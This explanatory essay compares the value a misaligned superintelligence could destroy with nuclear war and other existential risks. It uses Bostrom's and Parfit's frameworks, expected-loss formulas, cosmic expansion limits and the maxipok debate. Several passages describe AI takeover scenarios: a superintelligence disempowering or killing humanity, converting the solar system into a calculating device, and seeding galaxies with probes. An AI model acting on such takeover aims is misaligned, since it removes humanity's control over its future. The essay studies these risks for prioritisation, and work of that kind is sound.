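# How much value a misaligned superintelligence could destroy, compared with nuclear war and other existential risks

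## What counts as the value lost in a catastrophe

An existential risk threatens the whole future of humanity, not only the people alive when disaster strikes. Writers often list three man-made ones together: nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 with the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. The signatories, who included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for mitigating the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

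Two risks can deserve equal priority even if one would destroy a thousand times as much value as the other, because priority depends on how likely each outcome is and how far our actions can change the odds, as well as on how bad it would be. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judges a risk's seriousness by roughly the same considerations. The press release's headline put AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories endorsed only the sentence beneath it, which does not rank the risks by size. The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), aimed only to open up discussion.

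### Takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe

Talk of AI "wiping us out" conflates several events. A *misaligned superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than humans in almost every field, whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want. An *AI takeover* happens when misaligned AI gains effectively all power on Earth, whether or not humans survive. *Human extinction* means that no humans are left. A *global catastrophe* is a disaster that kills or harms people worldwide but from which civilisation may recover. An *existential catastrophe* is the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. This definition goes back to Bostrom's paper.

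An AI takeover could destroy almost all of the future's value without causing human extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a superintelligence that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, yet conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas. Guesses about the death toll of a takeover differ. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts many deaths but describes literal extinction as unlikely, while *John Clark Levin's Shortform* predicts either relatively few deaths or outright extinction.

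A war could kill billions of people without being an existential catastrophe. Suppose a nuclear war kills most people on Earth, but the survivors manage to keep farming and preserve their books, and five centuries later their descendants have a civilisation as capable as today's. The war would have caused more suffering than anything in recorded history, but humanity's long-run potential would remain. Bostrom likewise classed a world war with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as "endurable" global risks, because humanity could eventually recover from them. He also didn't consider a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan an existential risk, though it might destroy the cities it hit.

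*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if a superintelligence killed every human being and then carried on by itself, human-originating civilisation would not end. Toby Ord, another philosopher of existential risk, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and *Are existential risks just about humanity*, an essay on that definition, takes "humanity" to include its descendants as well as *Homo sapiens*. Whether an AI that humans built and then lost control of is a descendant worth having depends on what it would do with the future. So a takeover that kills everyone destroys that potential, and counts as existential, only if the AI's own future would be much less valuable than ours.

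### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes by the way in which the potential goes. In 2002 he gave the classes names that he took in part from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". His later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) has plainer names, which match the old ones roughly one for one:

- **Extinction** ("bangs"): intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or by design.
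- **Permanent stagnation** ("crunches"): human life goes on, but humanity never reaches the far higher level of technology and ability that Bostrom called posthumanity.
- **Flawed realisation** ("shrieks"): some civilisation does reach that level, in a form that covers only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- **Subsequent ruination** ("whimpers"): an advanced civilisation arises and then drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or all but disappeared.

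Nuclear war could be either a bang or a crunch. Bostrom put "nuclear holocaust" second in his list of bangs, which he ordered very roughly, as a basis for discussion, by how likely each was to cause extinction. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth and an engineered virus fifth. He also thought people could survive an all-out nuclear war, in which case the danger would be a crunch. The survivors might find that their ancestors had used up the easily reached coal, oil and ores, and might never recover. He thought crunches much less probable than bangs overall.

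Bostrom lists AI twice, once among the bangs and once among the shrieks. The bang is a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked. The shriek is a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues its faulty goals. A footnote adds that a superintelligence that merely held humanity back for ever would also be a shriek, unless it was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. The first example doesn't fit well among the bangs, because the calculating device would still be working after the last human died, with a solar system's worth of matter at its disposal. If it went on to spread through space, flawed realisation would describe the result better than extinction, whatever happened to the humans.

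All four classes share a label that indicates little about the size of the loss. Bostrom's grid classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and every existential risk falls in the global and terminal box. A future that keeps a tenth of its potential and a future that keeps none are both "drastic" losses. There is also no settled definition of what must be lost. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Greaves surveys the possible definitions and asks, among other things, whether to define the term by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value, which is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. If a war leaves the survivors an even chance of rebuilding, the best future open to them may be as good as before, so their potential is intact, but the expected value has dropped by about half. Expected value is more useful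 for comparing the sizes of catastrophes because it reflects that drop.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The classic argument that size matters is older than any of this vocabulary. Near the end of his book *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asks his readers to compare three outcomes. In the first the world stays at peace, in the second 99 per cent of people die in a nuclear war, and in the third the war leaves nobody alive. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asks which of the two differences is greater. He believes most people would choose the difference between peace and 99 per cent, since that is where nearly all the deaths are. He thinks the difference between 99 and 100 per cent is very much greater, because killing everyone would also prevent all future civilisation. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation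 began only a few thousand years ago. If its whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second.

Parfit thought two quite different groups would accept this. Classical utilitarians would accept it because extinction would prevent a vast amount of possible happiness. People who care little about total happiness but a great deal about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world would also accept it, because the highest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries. Unlike classical utilitarians, the second group need not think that a future with twice as many people would be twice as good, which matters when the figures for future populations are very large.

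The utilitarian group holds the *total view*, on which an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, no matter who has it or when. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome's value depends on how it affects particular people, and creating extra happy people adds no value in itself. Someone who holds this view will tend to side with the majority in Parfit's comparison, because going from peace to 99 per cent killed means ninety-nine times as many deaths as going from 99 to 100 per cent. For the same reason, they will see little difference between a takeover and a pandemic if both kill everyone alive.

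Parfit rejected person-affecting principles as a guide to the far future. Large policies change who will be born. A policy can therefore do great damage two centuries from now without being worse for any particular person, because different people would have existed under a better policy. He admitted that he had not found a theory to replace these principles. The simple total view implies what he named the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than billions of excellent ones.

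*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly, or most, in today's most important decisions. The total view easily leads to longtermism, but *Beyond Existential Risk* holds that a wide variety of other moral views do too. An aside by Bostrom shows how much the choice among these views matters. He wrote that if a desirable future had to include as many as possible of the people now alive, an eighty-year transition to a fully developed posthuman world would be a major existential disaster even if it went smoothly, because almost all of those people would be dead by then.

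### A loss is a difference between two futures

Parfit's argument compares the future after each war with the future without it. The value lost in a catastrophe is the value of the future that would otherwise have existed, minus the value of the future that follows instead. To compare a war with a takeover, we therefore need to know how valuable humanity's future would have been without either, and how valuable the future would be after each.

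Set the first at 1. That figure stands for the expected value of a human-run future as it would really turn out, with its mistakes and injustices, so it is not the value of a perfect world. Five quantities then carry the comparison:

- *p* is the probability that a given catastrophe happens.
- *q*, the recovery chance, is the probability that humanity afterwards regains the future it would otherwise have had.
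- *r*, the replacement share, is the share of the resources humanity would have used that others (aliens, or a later species on Earth) would use if humanity did not.
- *a*, the relative value of replacements, is how much value those others would produce per unit of resources, where humans produce 1.
- *m*, the relative value of an AI-run future, is how much value a misaligned AI's future would contain, again with the human-run future at 1. It can be negative.

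Start with a catastrophe that has nothing to do with AI, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. With probability *q* humanity recovers and the future is worth 1 after all. With probability 1 − *q* it does not, and then others use a share *r* of the resources and produce *a* per unit, which comes to *ra*. The expected value after the catastrophe is thus *q* + (1 − *q*)*ra*. Subtract that from 1, tidy up, and multiply by the probability that the catastrophe happens in the first place:

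expected loss = *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *ra*)

If nobody survives, *q* is zero and the middle term drops out.

On this measure, the value lost in going from peace to Parfit's war that kills 99 per cent of people is (1 − *q*)(1 − *ra*), and the further loss in going from there to extinction is *q*(1 − *ra*). The ratio of the second loss to the first is *q*/(1 − *q*), whatever the aliens do. If the survivors have a 90 per cent chance of regaining the old future, the second loss is nine times the first. If they have an even chance, the two losses are equal. If they will probably never recover, the first loss is greater, as most people believe, though not for the reason they have in mind. So Parfit's claim that the second loss is "very much greater" requires a high chance of recovery as well as a long future.

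Now take a takeover by an AI that expands into space. It uses the resources that humanity would have used, and its future is worth *m*:

expected loss = *p*(1 − *m*)

This formula omits *q* on the assumption that humans do not win back control from a superintelligence. It also omits *r* and *a*, because the AI is already using the resources that a later species or aliens might otherwise have had. If an AI destroyed humanity and then broke down, or never left Earth, most of those resources would remain free, and the first formula would fit better, with *q* at or near zero.

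If the two disasters are equally likely, the takeover is worse exactly when *m* is smaller than *q* + (1 − *q*)*ra*, that is, when the AI's future is worth less than the future we could expect after the war. For illustration only, let *p* be 5 per cent for each disaster, *q* be 0.9, and *r* and *a* both be 0.5. The expected loss from the war is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.00375. If *m* is 0.1, the expected loss from the takeover is 0.045, twelve times as large. If *m* is 0.95, it is 0.0025, less than the loss from the war. If *q*, *r* and *m* are all zero, each disaster's expected loss equals its probability *p*, so the comparison depends only on how likely each one is.

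The formulas are crude in several ways. They leave out the deaths and suffering in the catastrophe itself, which are a negligible part of the loss on the total view if the future is very large, but most of it on a person-affecting view. They allow only for full recovery or none, whereas survivors might rebuild late or build a harsher civilisation than the one they lost. They treat each disaster separately, although a nuclear war might delay advanced AI, and a humanity that recovered from the war would still face the risk of an AI takeover. They also weight losses strictly by probability, so a one per cent chance of losing everything counts the same as the certain loss of one per cent.

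Setting the value of the human-run future at 1 also assumes that this future would be good on balance. Someone who expected it to contain more suffering than happiness would need a different scale, because they would not count its disappearance as a loss.

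## How much the reachable universe could hold

We can compare nuclear war with an AI takeover by setting the value of a human-run future at 1, without knowing how large that future is. Its absolute size matters when we weigh either disaster against the deaths of people alive today, or ask whether a small change in the odds is worth much effort. Published estimates of the number of future lives range from 10¹⁶ to more than 10⁵². All but the smallest assume that civilisation leaves Earth, so they depend on how far it could spread.

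### Why expansion sets a limit

Galaxies are moving apart because the space between them is stretching, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Gravity holds smaller structures together, from planets up to clusters of galaxies. The 55 galaxies of the Local Group, including the Milky Way, will therefore stay together, but everything beyond the group is receding at an increasing rate. In the standard cosmological model, this acceleration is caused by dark energy, an unexplained form of energy that fills space at a constant density. If the model is right, large distances will eventually double every 12 billion years.

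Light that leaves Earth today will never reach most of the galaxies we see, however long it travels, because space is expanding. On a map that shows the galaxies at their present spacing, each light year of travel (the distance light covers in a year) crosses less of the map as space stretches. If distances doubled every 12 billion years from today onwards, light would cross about 8.7 billion light years of the map during the first doubling, half as much during the second, half of that during the third, and so on, never exceeding 17.3 billion in total. The reach is the integral of *c*/*s*(*t*) from now to the end of time, where *c* is the speed of light and *s*(*t*) is the scale of space relative to today. The integral is finite because *s* grows exponentially.

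In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) does this calculation with the measured amounts of matter and dark energy. He gets a slightly lower figure, 16.5 billion light years, because space is now stretching slightly faster than it will in the long run. He calls the sphere of this radius the affectable universe. The observable universe extends further, to 46.4 billion light years, because its most distant light set out when space was far smaller. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can currently observe could be reached, even by a light signal.

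The reachable part is also shrinking. Each year its radius falls by about one light year, and about three galaxies, or one part in five billion, move out of reach. By Ord's figures, a civilisation that waited a million years before setting out would lose about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, one that waited 100 million years about 2 per cent, and one that waited a billion years about 20 per cent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be reachable.

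How much of the universe ships can reach depends far more on their speed than on how early they leave. Ships that maintain a tenth of the speed of light get a tenth as far as light does, so the sphere they can explore has a thousandth of the volume.

### How a civilisation could spread

Whether a spacecraft could approach the limit for light depends on engineering. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) try to answer this using technologies that don't yet exist but that known physics allows. They assume that people will eventually be able to do deliberately anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task they can perform. Self-replicating machines then look feasible, since living things already replicate. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram and use sunlight and soil to grow into oaks that produce more acorns.

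Their project starts on Mercury with a square kilometre of solar panels. Machines use the power to mine the planet, throw the material into orbit and turn it into mirrors, which gather more sunlight to power faster mining. Growth is exponential, so most of the planet's mass is removed in the last four of the 31 years it takes to dismantle it. The resulting swarm of collectors around the Sun powers electromagnetic launchers, which fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy, with no stops except perhaps to get clear of the Milky Way. Each probe may coast for billions of years before it brakes, lands on an asteroid or a planet, and makes copies of itself for the other stars of its new galaxy.

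The payload, including its AI, weighs 30 grams. Nearly all the rest of the probe is the rocket that stops it. Braking 30 grams from half the speed of light takes about 31 tonnes of nuclear-fission rocket, and braking it from 99 per cent would take more than the mass of Jupiter, so the faster probes need fusion or antimatter. Launching one or more probes at every galaxy in range would then require the following:

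| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Farthest reach | Bright galaxies in reach | Time for the swarm to supply the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

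Probes launched at half the speed of light get only about a quarter as far as light, because they coast and the expansion of space gradually slows them down. In case a 30-gram replicator proves far too optimistic, Armstrong and Sandberg also use a 500-tonne replicator from a cautious 1980 design. Launching the heavier probes would take the swarm's entire energy output for 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journey.

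Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest points in their analysis. At 99 per cent of light speed, hitting a grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is exp(*dAρ*), where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies this is about 31, which they round up to 40. They warn that if large grains were ten times as common, leaving the Local Group would become problematic. Their formula gives a milder result: with forty probes, one would still get through to a tenth of the distance, about 1.3 billion light years, which is far outside the Local Group. However, a sphere of that radius would hold only about a thousandth as many galaxies.

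The plan doesn't require a human on board or in charge, so a misaligned superintelligence that had taken over Earth could launch the same probes and reach the same galaxies, as the takeover formula assumes.

### Counting galaxies and stars

Ord counts about 20 billion affectable galaxies, nearly five times as many as Armstrong and Sandberg count for their fastest probe. Two differences explain most of the gap. Ord's sphere has nearly twice the volume, because he uses the distance light can reach, 16.5 billion light years, while their fastest probe reaches 13.3 billion. He also counts slightly more than twice as many galaxies per unit of volume, because he uses a later survey estimate of all galaxies, while they include only "bright" ones. He warns that future telescopes may find many more small, faint galaxies, which would raise the count without adding much matter.

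Stars would be a better unit than galaxies, but we know their number less well. Ord estimates 10²¹ to 10²³, while Bostrom has elsewhere given 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. Bostrom's low and high figures roughly match 116 million and 4.1 billion galaxies (the counts for half the speed of light and for 99 per cent of it) with ten or twenty billion stars in each, whereas Ord's range implies at least fifty billion stars per galaxy. Together, the estimates span five powers of ten. This uncertainty affects the estimated number of lives much less than assumptions about the inhabitants do.

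### From stars to lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers only the Virgo Supercluster, a small part of the reachable universe that includes the Milky Way. He assumes it contains 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could support 10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³ people at a time. If each life lasts a century, every second without this population means more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) fewer lives.

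He then replaces the people with digital minds. One estimate holds that a star, together with a computer the size of a planet, could power 10⁴² operations per second. A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating enough surroundings to give the mind ordinary experiences wouldn't add much. So:

1. One star could run 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ minds at once.
2. The supercluster could run 10¹³ × 10²⁵ = 10³⁸ minds.
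3. If each subjective life lasts a century, that is 10³⁸ lives per century, or about 10²⁹ per second.

The switch to digital minds multiplies the result by 10¹⁵, while the physics of stars and galaxies stays exactly the same.

Ten years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* estimated how many lives the whole future could hold, instead of the number per century. Its smallest estimate assumes no space travel. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and can sustain a billion people, there will be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Even on this estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation.

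The next figure, 10³⁴ years of biological human life, assumes that humans spread through a reachable region with a radius of 15.5 billion light years, and that one star in a thousand has a planet that a billion people can inhabit for a billion years. Working backwards from the total gives about 10¹⁹ stars and 10¹⁶ inhabited planets. Each planet supports 10¹⁸ life-years, the same as Earth alone, so the increase to 10³⁴ comes entirely from the number of planets.

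For digital minds, the figure is 10⁵⁴ subjective life-years, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Bostrom again assumes 10²⁵ minds per star, and he assumes that the stars last 5 billion years on average. The second jump is a factor of 10²⁰. Nearly all of it comes from replacing an average of a million people per star with 10²⁵ minds, and the longer time span contributes a factor of five.

Bostrom calls these figures lower bounds, and there are ways to exceed them. Ord points out that stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can radiate 5.7 per cent. Computers also need less energy to erase a bit when they run colder, and expansion is cooling the universe. A civilisation that saved its fuel for 500 billion years might be able to do a trillion times as much computing with it, if it could build hardware that works reliably at such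 low temperatures, which Ord doubts. The estimates are not equally conservative, however. The one for the supercluster assumes 10¹⁰ biological people around every average star, ten thousand times as many as the 2013 assumptions do, although Bostrom presents it as the more cautious of his two 2003 estimates.

### Why delay matters little beside risk

Bostrom argues that, even with 10²⁹ lives at stake every second, a utilitarian should care much more about reducing existential risk than about speeding up technology. Any delay we could realistically influence would last years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future lasts a billion years and its value is spread evenly over that time, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it. Raising the probability of losing everything by one percentage point causes the same expected loss. Bostrom accordingly judges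 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The shrinking of the reachable universe is an even weaker reason to hurry. Ord calculates that waiting about 50 million years would lose 1 per cent of its volume. He adds that a year's delay would cause no net loss if it improved the quality of what civilisation went on to do in each galaxy by one part in five billion.

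A nuclear war that set humanity back by ten thousand years would lose us about two millionths of the reachable galaxies, provided that the survivors' descendants then had the future we would have had. On the total view, a late recovery is therefore almost as good as a prompt one, so the recovery chance *q* can include both.

The exchange rate assumes that the delay itself is safe. Ten million years on a single planet would not be, because humanity would be exposed to every earthly danger the whole time. Even if the yearly chance of extinction were one in a billion, the wait would add about a percentage point of risk. So the comparison supports spending years or centuries to make a dangerous step safer, but it's a poor argument for waiting millions of years.

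People who hold a person-affecting view also have reason to hurry. Bostrom notes that people now alive would gain enormously from the settlement of space if they lived long enough to share in it, perhaps through a medical breakthrough that halts ageing. On a slow, safe path, they would die before settlement began. Someone who counts only the interests of people now alive may therefore reasonably accept some risk of a global catastrophe to reduce the risk that they die of old age.

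### If dark energy is weakening

All these distances assume that dark energy stays constant, which Ord cautioned in 2021 was not settled. The best recent test comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). *Precision Constraints on New Dark Energy Parametrization from DESI BAO DR2* (2026) describes it as a survey of roughly 30 million galaxies and quasars (the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies). Sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart. Astronomers can calculate that distance. By measuring how large it appears at different times in the universe's history, they can work out how fast space was expanding.

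In March 2025 the DESI team released cosmological results from its second batch of data (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025, *DESI DR2 Results II*). The batch covers the first three years of observing and, according to *An updated constraint on the Effective Field Theory of Dark Energy* (2025), contains more than twice as many observed fields as the first. When the team combined it with the Planck satellite's measurements of the oldest light in the universe, a changing dark energy fitted the data better than a constant one, at a significance of 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a preference that strong about once in 500 tries.

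The strength of the evidence against a constant dark energy depends on which catalogue of supernovae researchers use. Supernovae are exploding stars that provide another measure of distance. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports 2.8, 3.8 and 4.2 sigma with three different catalogues, while physicists normally require 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. Differences this large might partly reflect how astronomers compiled the catalogues. The evidence is strong enough to make a constant dark energy doubtful, but not strong enough to justify replacing that assumption.

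How a change would affect the reachable region depends on *w*, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. Constant dark energy has *w* = −1, and Ord describes three alternatives. If *w* lies between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite, though the boundary is further out. If *w* stays above −1/3, expansion no longer accelerates and the boundary disappears, so a civilisation could eventually reach any galaxy. If *w* is below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, which would leave much less time for everything.

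The DESI results favour a dark energy that is now weakening, which would enlarge the reachable region, perhaps without limit. But they don't show how far the weakening will go. The usual fit is *w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *s*), where *s* is again the scale of space and a negative *w*ₐ corresponds to weakening. If we extend this formula into the future, *w* rises for ever, simply because *s* does. Cosmologists chose the formula as a convenient description of the past, and it is a poor guide to the next hundred billion years.

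Unlimited reach would not necessarily give a civilisation unlimited resources. Ord notes that most matter may have decayed by the time anyone reached the most distant galaxies, and that a civilisation that could expand without limit would eventually meet others. A larger reachable universe wouldn't change the ratio between the two disasters if it enlarged humanity's future and the AI's future by the same factor.

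### What the numbers take for granted

The estimate depends most on the assumption that digital minds can have wellbeing. If a program that performs the same operations as a brain feels nothing, the estimate falls from 10⁵⁴ life-years to 10³⁴. Even the smaller figure may be harder to reach without digital minds. Ord thinks journeys of millions of years would be particularly difficult for biological humans, and the 30-gram probe could carry people only as data. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of suitably arranged diamond could store the contents of tens of millions of brains, but those people would need a computer to live on at their destination. Biological humans would have to survive the trip or be grown there from stored genetic information.

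The figures for the whole reachable universe also assume travel close to the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, a civilisation would reach 99.9 per cent less matter, which cuts the estimate by a factor of 1,000. If it could never leave the Local Group, it would have 55 galaxies instead of 20 billion, which cuts the estimate by a factor of about 360 million. With digital minds, that would still leave about 10⁴³ lives, far more than the 10¹⁶ that Earth alone could support. An argument that needs only a very large number of lives therefore depends much less on intergalactic travel than on digital minds.

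Bostrom and Ord calculate what a civilisation could use if no others competed for it. Bostrom considered a single supercluster partly because the larger the region, the less sure we can be that other civilisations won't have settled parts of it before we arrive. The estimates also assume a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. Ord thinks settlement would help it survive, since a disaster in one galaxy would spare the others, but he says the settlers' values might drift so far that quite different aims replaced their own. A lasting risk of this kind is a reason to lower the expected total.

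Finally, converting numbers of lives into value assumes that value grows in proportion to resources, so that a second galaxy full of happy people adds as much as the first. Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, that one person's welfare counts for no less because many others exist, and that a good life counts the same whenever it happens. He argues that these conditions can be loosened. If diversity is part of what makes a future good, additional people may add less and less of it, but the total value can still be enormous as long as some other important part keeps adding up. Value can't keep adding up this way if it has an upper bound. If a single well-run galaxy could achieve nearly everything worth achieving in art, science and justice, losing the other 20 billion galaxies would matter very little.

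## The view that all existential catastrophes lose about the same

If value keeps adding up from galaxy to galaxy, nearly all of it lies in the distant future, and any event that closes off that future loses nearly all of it. Bostrom makes the strongest case for this view. On this argument, three outcomes are almost equally bad: a war kills the last human being, an AI kills everyone and fills the galaxies with something worthless, or humanity lives on in comfort but never leaves Earth. This holds even though the outcomes would be very different for the people who go through them.

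Stagnation is the hardest of the three to accept as a loss comparable to extinction, since it need not kill anyone. On Bostrom's 2013 figures, however, a humanity confined to Earth would have only 1/10¹⁶ of the life-years that biological humans could have by spreading through the reachable universe. Extinction would lose that fraction too, but on the total view the difference is too small to affect any decision.

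Small departures from zero don't change the conclusion either. Suppose that after a war that killed everyone, aliens would replace 0.1 per cent of the lost value (*ra* = 0.001), and that a misaligned AI's future would be worth 2 per cent of ours (*m* = 0.02). The war then loses 99.9 per cent of the future's value and the takeover 98 per cent. Nobody can estimate the probability of either disaster to within 2 per cent, so the comparison depends on the probabilities and how easily we can lower them. If the same money would cut the chance of a takeover by 0.1 percentage points or the chance of an extinction-level pandemic by 0.2 points, it should go to preventing the pandemic, even if the takeover is more likely.

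### Maxipok

Bostrom turned this into a rule he called maxipok, under which people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He had already argued in *Astronomical Waste* that for utilitarians who weigh outcomes strictly by probability, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". But he described maxipok as a rule of thumb at best.

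The rule follows from a calculation of expected value. The expected value of the future is the chance of an OK outcome times the average value of OK futures, plus the chance of catastrophe times the average value of futures after a catastrophe. If futures after a catastrophe are worth almost nothing, the second product is close to zero. If we also cannot change the average value of OK futures, we can raise the expected value much only by making an OK outcome more likely.

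Maxipok requires two assumptions, but the claim that all existential catastrophes lose about the same amount of value requires only the first. Most of the criticism has focused on the second.

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that our effects on the far future matter most, but doubted that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve it. He pointed to a wider class of effects called trajectory changes, which are lasting shifts in the way the world develops. For example, the US Constitution could easily have been a different document, and it is now hard to alter. By contrast, Edison's invention of the light bulb mostly changed when people got electric light, because someone else would have invented it if he hadn't. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme trajectory change, but much smaller ones might be easier to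 bring about and therefore better to work on.

Bostrom answered in an e-mail that Beckstead published. He wrote that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it amounts only to "do what is best" and reaches "perfect sterility". He added that many trajectory changes are already existential catastrophes, because the term covers getting stuck for ever in a radically worse state. He granted that the concept is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and that we would need a more complicated calculation if they vary continuously. In support of a sharp division, he noted that extinction is "quite dichotomous" and mentioned the idea that many good enough civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". He also conceded that in some scenarios global values and coordination might vary more or less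 continuously, and the long-term outcome with them. He therefore presented the sharp division as a reasonable guess about the future that could have exceptions.

### Splitting an action's effect in two

MacAskill and Assadi (2026) named this view *Dichotomy* and rejected it in *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their longer paper *Beyond Existential Risk*. They define it precisely as the claim that the difference human-originating life makes to the value of the universe is very strongly bimodal. On this view, most of the probability is in two clusters, one near zero and one at some high value, and nothing we do can move the future anywhere else.

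To test maxipok against this, *Beyond Existential Risk* splits what an action achieves into two parts. Call the action *x*, and compare it with a baseline *b*, which is to waste the time or money in question. Count the future after an existential catastrophe as zero. Then:

- *Px* and *Pb* are the probabilities that no existential catastrophe happens, given the action and given the baseline.
- *Kx* and *Kb* are the expected values of the future if no such catastrophe happens, again given the action and the baseline.

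The expected value with the action is *Px* times *Kx*, and without it *Pb* times *Kb*. Subtract the second from the first, then add and subtract *Px* times *Kb*, and the result is:

overall impact = (*Px* − *Pb*)*Kb* + *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*)

The first term is the action's *existential impact*, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its *trajectory impact*, the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. If Dichotomy is true, *Kx* can hardly differ from *Kb*, so the second term is negligible. MacAskill and Assadi's version of Maxipok then holds, which is that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, an action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk.

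Their main example is a trade-off between the two terms. In it, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them will do so this century. A strong world government would cut that chance to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

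The baseline is the world without the government, with *Kb* set at 1. *Pb* is 0.99, *Px* is 1 and *Kx* is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1, or +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05), or −0.05. Overall the government makes things worse by 0.04, yet under maxipok we should still choose it, because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99 to 100 per cent. The government would be the better choice only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent.

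Wherever we draw the line between OK and not OK, maxipok doesn't account for how far an outcome falls on either side. A defender might want to count the permanent 5 per cent loss as an existential catastrophe too, so that maxipok rules out the government. But maxipok would then rule out the government even if the terrorists had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, when a future worth 0.95 is plainly better than an even chance of nothing.

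MacAskill and Assadi stipulate the 5 per cent. Their example proves that maxipok would be a bad rule to follow in a world where modest losses can become permanent, but someone who believes Dichotomy will deny that we live in such a world. MacAskill and Assadi consider three grounds for believing Dichotomy. One is that value has a low upper limit and most surviving societies would come close to it. That claim is part of the dispute over whether astronomical numbers should count at all. The other two are about what future societies would do with their resources.

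### Convergence on a near-best society

Bostrom's remark about the optimal track suggests that a civilisation is either drawn towards the best possible future or misses it, much as an object passing a planet either falls into its gravity or flies off. On this view, as *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates it, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90 per cent.

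The objection to this is that an immortal dictator might control the whole world. Competition couldn't push him towards any particular kind of society. He might learn what is morally best and not care, or he might avoid moral arguments because he suspects they would change his mind. A society with less concentrated power could fail in the same ways, or be constrained by its earlier decisions.

The best argument for convergence comes from economics. Suppose people get satisfaction *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) from spending *x* on themselves and *y* on doing good, where each further unit of *x* adds less and less but each unit of *y* adds about the same. If *f*(*x*) is 1000 ln *x* and *g*(*y*) is only 0.001*y*, a person spends up to a million units on herself, because beyond that another unit would add less than 0.001. She gives away nothing if she has one million, but 99.9999 per cent of her fortune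 if she has a trillion. If the people of the far future are rich enough, they would spend almost everything they own on doing good, even if they only weakly wished to do good.

However, selfish wishes can keep growing with wealth too. Some people might want to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive is satisfied once they are, but if many people want this, no amount of resources will satisfy them all. People who want to do good may also pursue the wrong things. MacAskill and Assadi imagine people who use the cosmos to build endless temples to their favoured god.

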